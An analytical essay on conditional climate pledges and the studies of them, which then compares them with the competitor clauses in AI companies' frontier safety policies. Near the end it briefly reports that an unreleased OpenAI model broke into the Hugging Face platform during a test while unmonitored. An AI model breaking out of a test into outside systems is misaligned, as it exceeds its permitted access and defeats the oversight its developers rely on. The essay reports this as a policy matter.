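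The recipient also has a reason to set its unconditional target too low. Suppose a country expects to cut its emissions by 20 per cent on its own because solar power has become cheap there. It promises only 10 per cent unconditionally, and 30 per cent for $20 billion. Donors appear to be buying 20 percentage points of cuts at $1 billion each, but 10 of those points would have happened without their money, so they are paying $2 billion for each additional point. Donors can't easily find this out, since the government knows more than they do about its own costs and plans.

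Inflated projections have a similar effect. Indonesia measures its targets against the emissions it expects without new policies. If that projection were 10 per cent too high, the 31.89 per cent cut would really be about 25 per cent. Such an error need not be dishonest, since finance ministries like to forecast fast growth, which raises projected emissions.

The actual pledges give mixed evidence on how often governments hold back cuts in order to be paid for them. Indonesia raised its unconditional target in 2022 before it had secured its partnership, and UNDP found a growing share of countries doing the same in the third round. Vietnam raised its unconditional target from 9 to 15.8 per cent in the same year, which suggests it was not holding back everything it could sell. But it also raised its conditional target from 27 to 43.5 per cent, so the extra cut it offered in return for support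 grew from 18 to almost 28 percentage points. A month later, it agreed on a partnership worth $15.5 billion.

Donors can also cheat by relabelling aid they would have given anyway. The least developed countries want to count only "new and additional" money provided as grants or on easy terms. The total depends heavily on the accounting rules. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that keeps the official count, put climate finance in 2022 at about $116 billion. Oxfam, which counted loans only for what they saved the borrower and discounted projects with a weak link to climate, put its real value at $28 to $35 billion. A country whose pledge depended on rich countries delivering their $100 billion could have judged the condition met or unmet, depending on which count it used.

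No official body would have decided whether the finance condition was met, although much of the evidence exists. Under Article 13 of the Paris Agreement, developed countries must report the support they give, and developing countries should report the support they need and receive.

The Montreal Protocol shows that a treaty can have a procedure for deciding whether support was adequate. Its Article 5 makes the ability of developing countries to comply depend on finance and technology. If a country finds that it can't meet its duties because support is inadequate, it may notify the secretariat, and the parties as a whole must decide at their next meeting what to do. Until they meet, nobody may start non-compliance proceedings against the country over those duties. A dedicated fund works out the extra cost of each project and pays it. This was easier to organise for a limited group of chemicals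 with known substitutes than it would be for energy, transport and farming.

### The case for letting poor countries set conditions

Despite these problems, poor countries have reasons to keep their conditions. Countries that have emitted little did not cause most of the warming, and their governments have many other uses for scarce money. If Malawi spends money on replacing a diesel generator, it can't spend that money on a clinic, and most of the climate benefit goes to people elsewhere. If Malawi promised this emissions cut unconditionally, it would have to break its promise or pay for something that richer countries agreed in 1992 to help fund.

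A conditional target also shows donors what a country thinks it could do with help, which a single low target would hide. Pauw and colleagues find that conditional plans are more common among the least developed countries and small island states than among other countries, which matches the priority the Paris Agreement gives these groups. Conditions would be harder to defend if mainly the richer developing countries used them.

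The fairness argument is strongest in the countries with the least to cut. The least developed countries produce only a few per cent of the world's emissions, while middle-income countries such as Indonesia and Vietnam burn large amounts of coal. A donor that wants the largest cut for its money will fund the middle-income countries first, while one that cares most about need will fund Malawi or Kiribati, and one budget can't fully do both. Devpolicy says conditions could help bring equity into the agreement but could also be a critical weakness in it, since poor countries will do less if rich ones fail to provide the money.

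Making a pledge conditional on finance works differently from making a threat. The EU could have tried to put pressure on other countries by refusing to raise its target to 30 per cent. A poor country that stays at its unconditional target because no money came may be unable to afford more, and its emissions are too small for its refusal to threaten other countries. Its influence depends on whether people in rich countries care. A survey experiment has examined this by studying willingness to fund countries with conditional pledges.

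### Proposed remedies

Pauw and colleagues want governments to agree on which measures a country may make conditional. They think most plans should have an unconditional core, including measures that cost nothing or save money. In the invented example, cheap solar power would fall into that core, and the country could no longer ask donors to pay for it. Somebody would still have to judge which measures are cheap. The 2018 rulebook for the Paris Agreement does not cover conditions, and the researchers hoped governments would add guidance on them when they revisited the rules in 2024. Governments postponed the discussion to 2026 and then failed to reach consensus in Antalya.

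Better cost estimates are easier to arrange, because each country can improve its own plan without anyone else's consent. Pauw and colleagues ask countries to state what kind of support they need and to back this up with credible costs and investment plans. They also ask donors to help prepare these plans, which would help when a donor is waiting for a plan that the recipient can't afford to write. Lam and Audino add that conditional targets should have clear bounds, so that outsiders can compare and measure them. A donor still can't be sure that a stated cost is honest, but several donors can at least examine the same figure.

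The remaining proposal is for donors to describe their planned support in their own NDCs. In a summary for Climate Strategies, Pauw and colleagues argue that this would recognise support as a contribution to the agreement in its own right. It would also put the support and the pledges that depend on it into the same kind of document, on the same five-year cycle. Denmark could write that it will provide a certain sum to close coal plants in Indonesia, and Indonesia could write which plants it will close for that sum. Neither would have to rely on a collective goal that doesn't specify who owes what. But parliaments usually vote on aid one year at a time, so a donor's five-year figure might be no firmer than the American pledge to Indonesia was.

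Payment by results avoids much of this, because the donor pays only after emissions have been cut. Norway agreed in 2010 to give Indonesia up to $1 billion for reducing emissions from deforestation. Indonesia later reported a reduction of about 11 million tonnes for 2016 and 2017, and after an independent check the two governments settled on a payment of $56 million, or $5 a tonne. Almost no NDC ties payment to an independently confirmed figure like this. Norway still had not paid by September 2021, and Indonesia ended the agreement over the delay. The two countries signed a new one a year later, and Norway then paid. Indonesia could wait five years for $56 million, but a poorer country that has to borrow before it can start would need some of the money up front.

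## Evidence on whether conditional pledges move others

The EU offered to cut its emissions by 30 per cent, hoping that other governments would do more, and many developing countries set conditional targets, hoping to attract money. The history of these pledges can't show whether they worked, because nobody knows what others would have done without them. Researchers have therefore tested conditional promises in laboratory experiments and surveys, and have searched national targets for signs that governments respond to one another.

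### One leader and three followers

In the contribution-mechanism experiments, every player could set conditions and a computer enforced them. But in climate politics, one large player often makes an offer that the others can take up or ignore. Helland, Hovi and Sælen (2018), in *Climate Leadership by Conditional Commitments*, studied this situation in a laboratory game in which one leader and three followers could contribute to a common project. They tested whether the followers' contributions and the group's total depended on how credible the leader's conditional promise was to the followers and how much difference keeping it would make to them.

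A hypothetical example shows why both things should matter. Suppose each contribution costs the contributor 4 and gives each of the four players 2. The leader promises to make two contributions if all three followers make one each. A follower who expects the other two to contribute gets 4 by refusing, because the leader then gives nothing. By contributing, the follower gets 6, which is 10 from the five contributions minus the 4 its own contribution costs.

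If the leader had promised only one contribution, the follower would get 4 whether it accepted or refused, so it would have no reason to accept. Credibility also matters. If the follower thinks the leader has only a 40 per cent chance of keeping the promise of two contributions, it can expect 3.6 from accepting, less than the 4 from refusing.

Helland and colleagues found that a leader's promise could help if it was credible or had large consequences for the followers. But each kind of promise had a statistically significant effect only if the leader did not gain disproportionately from the group's efforts.

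This limit doesn't follow from the invented numbers. If the leader got 3 from each contribution instead of 2, the leader would end with 7 rather than 2, but a follower would still get 6 by accepting and 4 by refusing. Followers who cared only about their own payoff would accept in both cases. The actual followers may have disliked helping someone who was already doing better than they were. They may also have suspected that a leader with so much to gain would contribute anyway, in which case they could refuse without losing the leader's contribution.

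Either reaction would be a problem in climate policy, where a country that offers to lead often has its own reasons for wanting others to follow. China, for example, makes most of the world's solar panels and profits when other countries buy them to cut emissions. But four people in a laboratory don't face pressure from voters or a coal industry, so the result is better evidence about how people judge an offer than about how governments respond to one.

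A leader can also act first without setting any conditions. Experiments have produced mixed results on whether leading by example raises average contributions, though followers usually give more when the leader gives more. *Leading by example to protect the environment* compared leaders who faced different costs in a game about a shared harm. Followers responded more strongly to a given example when it cost the leader more, but leaders set better examples when their costs were lower.

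### Foreign pledges and public opinion

A government could bargain in private, but it may announce a conditional offer publicly in the hope of changing opinion abroad. Foreign voters might learn from it that a better deal is available, or feel that their own country is falling behind. They might also find a public offer more believable, since a leader who breaks a public promise may lose support at home. But they might take the condition as a sign that the country making the offer doesn't much want to act.

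Aklin and colleagues ran three experiments in October 2021, in the week before the Glasgow climate conference, to test which effect is stronger. They surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, the United Kingdom, Germany, South Africa, India, China, Japan and Indonesia.

In the first experiment, respondents read that countries would need to cut emissions by an average of 30 per cent by 2030 to keep the planet safe, and that cuts can be expensive. They then chose a cut for their own country on a scale from 0 to 100. After some unrelated questions, they read about a pledge by a foreign country and chose again. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five versions of this pledge, scaled to their first answer. The table shows the five versions for somebody who first chose 30 per cent, with the plain 30 per cent pledge as the baseline.

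| Foreign country's pledge | Cut that respondents then wanted at home |
|---|---|
| 20% whatever others do | Lower |
| 20% whatever others do, and 10 points more if other countries agree to the same | Lower |
| 30% whatever others do | (comparison) |
| 30% whatever others do, and 10 points more if other countries agree to the same | No increase |
| 40% whatever others do | Slightly higher |

Only the unconditional 40 per cent pledge made people want more from their own country, and the effect was small. The second pledge in the table adds up to 30 per cent if other countries agree, but it did worse than an unconditional 30 per cent pledge. The fourth adds up to 40 per cent when its conditional part is included, but it did not have the effect of the unconditional 40 per cent pledge. Respondents seem to have given the conditional part little weight. Whether they thought the foreign country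 was similar to their own made no consistent difference.

Respondents may have had good reason to ignore the conditional part, because the extra 10 points depended on what "other countries" agreed to, and their own country could not meet that condition alone. The survey is therefore weak evidence about how people would react to an offer that their own country could trigger.

Many respondents may also have misunderstood the offer. Before the experiments, the researchers described a country that would cut pollution by 20 per cent, and by 10 points more if others acted. Asked how much the country would cut if the others did not act, 68 per cent of respondents correctly chose 20 per cent rather than 30. Someone guessing between two options is right half the time, so if everyone who did not understand the question guessed, only about 36 per cent understood it.

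The main results were the same among the people who answered correctly, but on that assumption, nearly half of them had guessed. A government that wants to influence foreign voters with a conditional pledge has the same difficulty, and those voters may see only a headline.

The sample has other limits. Respondents came from commercial online panels, and all the Indian respondents spoke English. The researchers had to leave the German answers out of this first experiment because of a coding error. Aklin and colleagues published the results as a working paper in August 2023.

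### Public support for sending money

The second experiment concerned pledges conditional on support. Each respondent saw three pairs of imaginary developing countries and chose which country in each pair should have priority for financial and technical help. Each country promised an unconditional cut of between 0 and 50 per cent, and some promised a further 10 percentage points if they received help. The descriptions also gave each country's income and who would monitor the agreement.

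Aklin and colleagues then compared pledges with the same total, such as an unconditional 30 per cent pledge and a 20 per cent pledge that rises to 30 per cent in return for help. Making the last 10 points conditional lowered support for funding a country unless its unconditional part was already high, and few developing countries promise that much unconditionally. The pattern was similar across the main donor countries in the sample.

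A donor who wanted the largest extra cut might make the opposite choice. If both countries do exactly what they promised, only money for the country with the conditional pledge buys any extra cuts, and it buys 10 points. The respondents apparently cared more about what a country would do by itself.

This may be because they took a condition as a sign that the country was not serious. Aklin and colleagues raise this possibility, citing David Victor, Marcel Lumkowsky and Astrid Dannenberg (2022) on the credibility of climate commitments. They add that a government that receives money for unfinished work has a reason to work slowly.

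A developing country that sets a low unconditional target has more to offer in return for money, but on this evidence it also loses public support in donor countries.

The experiment does not show how much funding a country loses by making a conditional pledge. Respondents chose which countries should come first, not how much to give overall, so a conditional pledge might lower a country's priority without changing total funding. Ministries and development banks also make most funding decisions without consulting the public, and they may know more than the respondents did about what a country can afford.

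### Conditions in one's own country's pledge

People liked conditions better in their own country's pledge. In the third experiment, respondents chose between pairs of pledges that their own government might make. Each pledge again included an unconditional cut of 0 to 50 per cent, and some added 10 percentage points if other countries agreed to the same.

When the total pledged cut was low, respondents preferred the whole pledge to be unconditional. At the highest totals, making the last 10 points conditional raised support by about 5 percentage points. A government that wants a very ambitious target may therefore win voters over more easily if part of the target depends on other countries. Respondents had just read that a 30 per cent cut was necessary, and their preference changed at around that total. If they had read that 40 per cent was necessary, it might have changed at a higher total.

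Results were broadly similar in Brazil, Indonesia and Mexico. Respondents there preferred an ambitious unconditional pledge to none, even though all three governments had made a large part of their climate action conditional.

On this evidence, Aklin and colleagues argue that conditional pledges mainly appeal to audiences at home. They accept that such pledges could still influence officials or interest groups who follow the negotiations closely.

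### Whether voters want to punish other countries

Other surveys have tested reciprocity without mentioning conditional pledges. Aklin and colleagues describe a 26-country study in which Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz (2014) found little evidence that people want their own country to do less when others do too little. Respondents did want their own country to do more when others did more.

In a 2016 experiment in China by Thomas Bernauer and colleagues, support also did not fall when other countries pledged to do less than was needed or fair. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer (2019), in *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*, surveyed people in China and the United States and concluded that other countries breaking their promises was also unlikely to reduce support.

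Surveys differ on how much reciprocity matters to the public. In a four-country comparison that Aklin and colleagues cite, it mattered to respondents in Norway and Sweden but much less to those in Canada and the United States. Another study found some people in the United States who would cooperate only if others did, but almost none in China. A third, in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, found that people wanted other countries to reciprocate, mainly because they thought it fair.

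In the first experiment in 2021, respondents wanted slightly less from their own country after reading about a weak foreign pledge. They may have moved towards the number they had just read, rather than wanting to punish anyone. People's answers can shift towards a number even when it carries little information, which might also explain why the plain 40 per cent pledge raised them.

Keohane and Oppenheimer doubt that the EU could credibly threaten to do less. If voters mostly don't want to retaliate, that doubt applies to other countries too, and downward conditions are hard to make believable. An upward condition doesn't have this problem at home, but the 2021 results suggest that foreign voters may take little notice of it.

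### National targets in 2015 and 2021

Governments may behave differently from survey respondents. In *From Gridlock to Ratchet*, the political scientist Sam Rowan compares the targets that countries set for Paris in 2015 with the ones they set for Glasgow in 2021. For 112 countries, he could convert both targets into percentage changes from 2010 emissions. Of these countries, 73 strengthened their targets, 9 kept them the same and 30 weakened them. The median change was 14 percentage points among countries that strengthened their targets and 40 among those that weakened them.

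Rowan uses the changes in countries' targets to test three views of climate politics. If governments free-ride, a country should weaken its target when its partners set strong ones. If domestic conflict alone determines a country's target, its partners' targets should make no difference. If governments cooperate conditionally, a country should strengthen its target when its partners set strong ones.

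In simplified form, his model is

Gᵢ = α + βPᵢ + θ Σⱼ wᵢⱼPⱼ + error.

Here Gᵢ is country i's Glasgow target and Pᵢ is its own Paris target. Including Pᵢ accounts for some countries always being more ambitious than others. The sum is the weighted average of the Paris targets of i's partners, where wᵢⱼ reflects how close partner j is to i and each country's weights add up to 1. A positive θ points to conditional cooperation and a negative one to free-riding.

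If a country does 60 per cent of its trade with a partner that promised a 30 per cent cut, and the rest with one that promised 5 per cent, its partners' trade-weighted average is 20 per cent. If the first partner had promised 40 per cent, the average would have been 26 per cent. Rowan's estimate of θ for trade partners is 1.01, so the country's predicted Glasgow target would have been about 6 percentage points stronger.

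Rowan also measures political closeness by how many international organisations two countries both belong to. The next table gives θ for each kind of partner. An asterisk marks estimates that are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Partners in the model | θ for political partners | θ for trade partners |
|---|---|---|
| Trade only | – | 1.01* |
| Political only | 4.27* | – |
| Both | 3.26* | 0.41 |
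| Both, allowing for differences between world regions | 5.00 | −0.08 |

The top two rows can't be compared directly because the average for political partners' targets varies much less between countries. Most governments belong to many of the same organisations, so their lists of political partners are similar. A typical difference (one standard deviation) in political partners' targets goes with a Glasgow target about 18 points stronger, compared with about 16 points for trade partners. In the model that includes both, the figures are 14 points for political partners and 6 for trade partners.

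Trade loses its apparent effect in that model because countries that trade heavily with each other also tend to belong to the same organisations, and the two averages have a correlation of 0.69. When a model includes both, the estimated effect of each reflects only what the other cannot explain, and political ties explain a little more.

Rowan thinks this is because officials who meet regularly in organisations learn which governments keep their word, and can pressure those that don't. The distinction is not firm, though. When he measures trade only in goods such as steel and cement, whose producers use a lot of energy and face foreign competition, neither estimate is statistically significant in the model with both.

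No version of Rowan's analysis clearly supports the free-riding prediction. Even among countries that compete in the same export markets, those whose rivals had set strong targets tended to strengthen their own.

### Common causes

Countries' targets can also move together because the same things affect them all. European countries belong to many of the same organisations, trade with each other, and have similar incomes and voters. If voters across Europe became more worried about climate change after 2015, all these governments might have raised their targets without responding to each other. In Rowan's model, this would still produce a positive θ.

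Controlling for each country's own Paris target removes causes that stay the same over time, but not those that changed between 2015 and 2021. Rowan tries to account for some of these by controlling for differences between world regions. The political estimate then stays large, but its margin of error grows, and the estimate narrowly misses significance when both kinds of partner are in the model. He argues that 112 observations are too few for this version. That may be true, but it also means the data cannot clearly separate the influence of partners from whatever neighbouring countries have in common.

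He also calculates that a hidden common cause would have to explain more than 19 per cent of the unexplained variation in both the Glasgow targets and partners' targets to reduce the political estimate to zero. Explaining 1.9 per cent of each would be enough to make the estimate statistically insignificant.

The political estimate also depends on how political ties are measured. Because each country's weights add up to 1, the main model ignores how many organisations the country belongs to. When Rowan takes this number into account, the estimate falls from 4.27 to 0.03. A further check suggests that partners' targets matter most for countries in few organisations and hardly at all for those in the most.

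Some of the changes in targets reflect new forecasts rather than new policies. Outside the high-income countries, emissions grew by about 2.4 per cent a year from 2000 to 2015. Countries in this group that weakened their targets expected growth of 2.1 per cent in their Paris plans but 4.2 per cent in their Glasgow plans. As with Indonesia's targets, a higher forecast lets a country emit more under the same percentage target.

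### Targets, laws and timing

Countries may also respond more to their trade partners' policies than to those partners' pledges. According to Aklin and colleagues, a 2022 draft of Rowan's study found that countries became more ambitious when their trade partners adopted more climate policies, but not when those partners made more ambitious pledges.

The published version doesn't repeat this pattern. Its main results show a link with trade partners' targets when political ties are left out. When Rowan counts partners' climate laws instead, he finds no significant link through trade but a clear one through political ties. This count is crude because it gives a carbon tax the same weight as a minor rule about one industry. Still, the evidence that governments trust laws more than pledges is weaker than it appeared in the draft.

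Rowan also looked at when 161 countries filed their new plans. Countries that traded heavily with the EU were especially likely to file between October 2020 and March 2021, just after the Commission proposed its stronger target. Countries that traded heavily with the United States were not especially likely to file after Biden presented the American target in April 2021. Rowan suggests governments doubted whether Biden could get climate legislation through Congress.

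This fits the idea that a believable pledge moves others more. But the UNFCCC had moved the deadline to the end of December 2020, in the middle of the period after the EU's announcement, so the EU's trade partners might have just been better at meeting deadlines. The dates also show only when a country filed, and a government can file on time without raising its target.

### A second study of peer influence

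Van Coppenolle (2025), in *The Power of Peers*, asks a similar question but measures ambition differently, by how much the world would warm by 2100 if every country were as ambitious as the one being assessed, under whichever standard of fairness suits that country best. The results range from 1.2°C for the most ambitious plans to more than 5.1°C for the least. Van Coppenolle tests seven kinds of peers in samples of about 140 countries.

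| Peers in the first round | Link with a country's second plan |
|---|---|
| Same world region | Converges |
| Similar level of democracy | Converges |
| Similar votes in the UN General Assembly | Converges (weaker evidence) |
| Same income group | Diverges |
| Shared international organisations | None found |
| Shared climate negotiating groups | None found |
| Similar government ideology | None found |

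In the regional model, when the plans of a country's neighbours were on average 1°C more ambitious, its own second plan was about 0.27°C more ambitious. This was the most stable result when Van Coppenolle changed the model. Within income groups, countries moved away from their group's average, some by becoming more ambitious, so this divergence does not by itself show free-riding.

Van Coppenolle's result for shared organisations contradicts Rowan's main finding. The studies measure ambition differently. Van Coppenolle also counts only the quarter of countries with which a government shares the most memberships and, unlike Rowan, does not make each country's weights add up to 1. Rowan's political estimate nearly disappears when he stops making the weights add up to 1, so this difference may explain part of the disagreement.

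Both studies find that countries in the same region tend to move in similar directions. Neither can show why, and Van Coppenolle stresses that the results are correlations. Neighbours may have copied each other, responded to the same drought, or hired the same consultants to write their plans.

### Answering a pledge and accepting an offer

Even if governments respond to each other's targets, this doesn't show that conditional offers work. In Rowan's data, a country that strengthened its target in 2021 may have been responding to targets its partners set six years earlier. Those partners had not promised to do more if it followed them. A country that accepts a conditional offer expects the other side to do more in return, and would lose that by refusing.

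In the ten-country case, a country gains by cutting if four others will cut only when it does. If those four have already cut unconditionally, it has no selfish reason to follow, because it gets 4 by doing nothing and 1 by cutting too. A government that follows anyway must have other reasons, such as pressure from voters who compare it with its neighbours, or lower costs because its competitors now face similar rules. An explicit conditional offer can change the decision of a government without such reasons, but only if that government believes the others will hold back when it refuses.

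The statistical studies were not designed to separate strong conditional pledges from strong unconditional ones, although respondents in the 2021 surveys reacted to the two quite differently. Van Coppenolle, for example, uses the most ambitious reading of each plan, so a country that promised 20 per cent, and another 20 if it received foreign money, would count as if it had promised all 40 unconditionally.

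A better test would record which countries made conditional offers to which others, what each offer required, and whether the recipients did more than similar countries that received no offer. The Copenhagen pledges provide few usable cases. The EU's condition was too vague for a recipient to know how much it had to do. Australia did publish numbers, but it was too small to expect its offer to influence China or the United States.

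## Clauses about competitors in AI companies' safety policies

Most conditional climate pledges that researchers have tested were offers to do more. AI companies' frontier safety policies more often let a company do less if a competitor is careless. These clauses are a few sentences long, and small differences in wording change what a company must do.

### Anthropic's policy before 2026

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless the company's safety measures kept the risks below acceptable levels.

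Anthropic's 2023 safety policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, a footnote covered competitors in general. Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, and this put the world at serious risk. Its reasoning was that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it did so, it would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

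This was a downward condition. Anthropic would judge the evidence against a competitor itself, and the footnote set no minimum that had to remain.

### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its safety policy in February and dropped the general promise to hold back any model without adequate safeguards. The company now says the old policy applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", but this overlooks that policy's footnote about competitors. Readers disagreed about how much had changed. Supporters of if-then commitments had discussed escape clauses for years, but many people had understood the policy as a promise to pause even if nobody else did.

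Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. The table shows the three commitments as they stand in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will very soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
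| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and to delay until it can |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

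The first promise to delay applies only while Anthropic has a clear lead, so it ends when a competitor catches up in capability, however careful that competitor is. The second promise then takes over if all the competitors near the frontier are careful. A single careless competitor near the frontier ends both promises, because Anthropic no longer has a clear lead and not everyone can make the safety argument.

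The rewrite also changed what happens when Anthropic lacks evidence. Under the old footnote, Anthropic had to keep its safeguards until it could show that a competitor was reckless. Now it has no duty to delay unless it has evidence that it is ahead or that its competitors are behaving well. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its best judgement.

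In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it. Version 3.4 adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing to improve its models' safety. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, a promise the policy does not contain.

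### When a model counts as highly capable

The two promises to delay apply only to highly capable models. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A model also counts if AI progress has doubled in speed, or is expected to, probably because AI systems do much of the research. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so a measure of computing and algorithms that normally grew 9-fold in a year would grow 81-fold.

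In July, Anthropic narrowed the second test. Progress must be at least twice both the pace the company would expect without AI's help and the best sustained pace it saw before AI contributed much. If progress holds steady only because AI tools make up for a slowdown elsewhere, the threshold is not crossed, even if progress would have been far slower without them.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published findings in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. That is close to the required factor of two, but the comparison addresses only one half of the test, and Anthropic decides whether its models have passed both halves.

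### What Anthropic does alone and what it asks of everyone

Version 3.4 separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Its own plans resemble the unconditional part of an NDC because the company expects to carry them out whatever others do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

If a model could replace the rare experts that a well-funded team would need to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more uses of the model. It recommends a stricter standard for the industry, under which a developer should show that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal the model or get round its safeguards. This probably means security at about the fourth of five levels defined by the research institute RAND, which should withstand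 most ordinary operations by leading state hackers.

These recommendations are closer to a country's opinion of what all countries should do than to the conditional part of an NDC. Only the appendix on competitors makes them something like a conditional promise, and only for highly capable models.

Anthropic's unconditional pledges also include some goals that it does not treat as hard commitments. It publishes these goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, grades itself on them in public, and promises to try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't meet it. In 2026, Anthropic finished a goal on automated testing of its safeguards early, and moved the date for an ambitious security project from May to September to work on more basic security first.

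The same split appears in Anthropic's steps to slow the use of AI in AI research. From November 2026, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, although Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time. It has not promised to move to 60 days if its competitors do. Such a promise would be an upward condition with a specific number, like the EU's offer to raise its emissions cut from 20 to 30 per cent.

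### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI kept a clause that lets it weaken its safety commitments in response to competitors. Its Preparedness Framework defines two levels of dangerous capability: High, for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for models that could open up new ones. OpenAI promises sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical model.

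OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds that the company may adjust these requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to meet four conditions:

1. rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed;
2. publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment;
3. assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
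4. keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level.

The fourth condition requires a level of safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* specifies this comparison, but the announcement does not. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

OpenAI itself judges whether all four conditions are met. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership decides. Australia's climate conditions at least had an outside check by the Climate Change Authority.

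Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. The title of a study by Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) states a broader objection: *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. If the ordinary requirements are already flexible, a company may not need a special clause to relax them.

OpenAI may change the clause. In August 2026, the company announced that it was rewriting the framework after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes the plans.

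### Google DeepMind and Meta

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind called the safety of advanced AI a global public good. It wrote that some safeguards do much less for society unless all relevant developers adopt them, and that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. This exception is wider than OpenAI's because it applies without any particular event happening first. Whether protocols are "similar" is as hard to check as whether emission cuts were "comparable" under the EU's climate offer.

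In its Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" one of several catastrophic scenarios. If a competitor had already released a model that enabled the same scenario, Meta could argue that its own did not do so uniquely. A company's safeguards can therefore depend on competitors through its capability test, even if its policy has no separate clause about them.

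| Policy | What a competitor must do | Who decides | What may change | Notice | Minimum that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024–2025 | Reach or near a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic | Its required safeguards | An acknowledgement of the overall risk | None stated |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Come close in capability without a strong safety argument | Anthropic | Its duty to delay no longer applies | An explanation in a risk report | Its own plan as a company |
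| OpenAI, 2025 | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI's leadership | Its required safeguards | A public acknowledgement | More protection than the competitor has |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Fail to adopt similar protocols | Google DeepMind | Its adoption of its own protocols | None stated | None stated |

Anthropic's procedure is the most detailed. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months. If it finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk, and justifies going ahead partly because competitors' systems pose risks anyway, it must compare its models and safeguards with theirs in the report. It must also describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument about competitors plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The trust has no financial stake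 in Anthropic and chooses some of its directors. Anthropic may remove sensitive details from the public version.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

By contrast, OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The Charter defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of the race to build AGI would leave too little time for safety. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

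The OpenAI Charter sets an upward condition under which OpenAI would stop competing and help a competitor. This is unusually generous, because a company that only matches its competitors' safeguards stays in the race. The promise also fits well with Anthropic's promise to delay while it leads. If Anthropic were clearly ahead and OpenAI helped it instead of competing, Anthropic could slow down without losing its lead to OpenAI.

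The Charter's trigger is weak, however, because OpenAI named nobody outside the company to decide whether another project shared its values or had a better-than-even chance of success. A company that has raised billions from investors has strong reasons to conclude that a competitor is not safe enough or not close enough to success. In a race among several developers, helping one would also do little to slow the others.

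### How much safety one careful company adds

Anthropic justified the 2026 change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others went ahead without strong ones, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

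A second reason is that the old policy discouraged honesty about risk. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had an incentive not to find that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, because this finding could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. The new policy reduces that incentive at lower thresholds, but the incentive remains for highly capable models, because declaring that a model is highly capable can trigger the promises to delay. The new clauses also give Anthropic an incentive to conclude that a competitor is close behind, because that would end its duty to delay as the leader.

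The first argument is more convincing for misuse than for accidents. If someone who wants help with a biological weapon can choose between three companies' equally capable models, and one has no safeguards, that person will use it, and the other two companies' safeguards will prevent little. But one company's carelessness doesn't make another company's accidents less likely. OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was not monitoring it, and the damage would have been the same however OpenAI's competitors behaved.

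Suppose that each of three companies has a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident in a year if it is careful and a 10 per cent chance if it is not, and that their accidents are independent. The chance of at least one accident is about 3 per cent if all three are careful and about 12 per cent if one is careless. If a second company then relaxes its safeguards, the chance rises to about 20 per cent, so that company could not reasonably claim to have added little to the risk.

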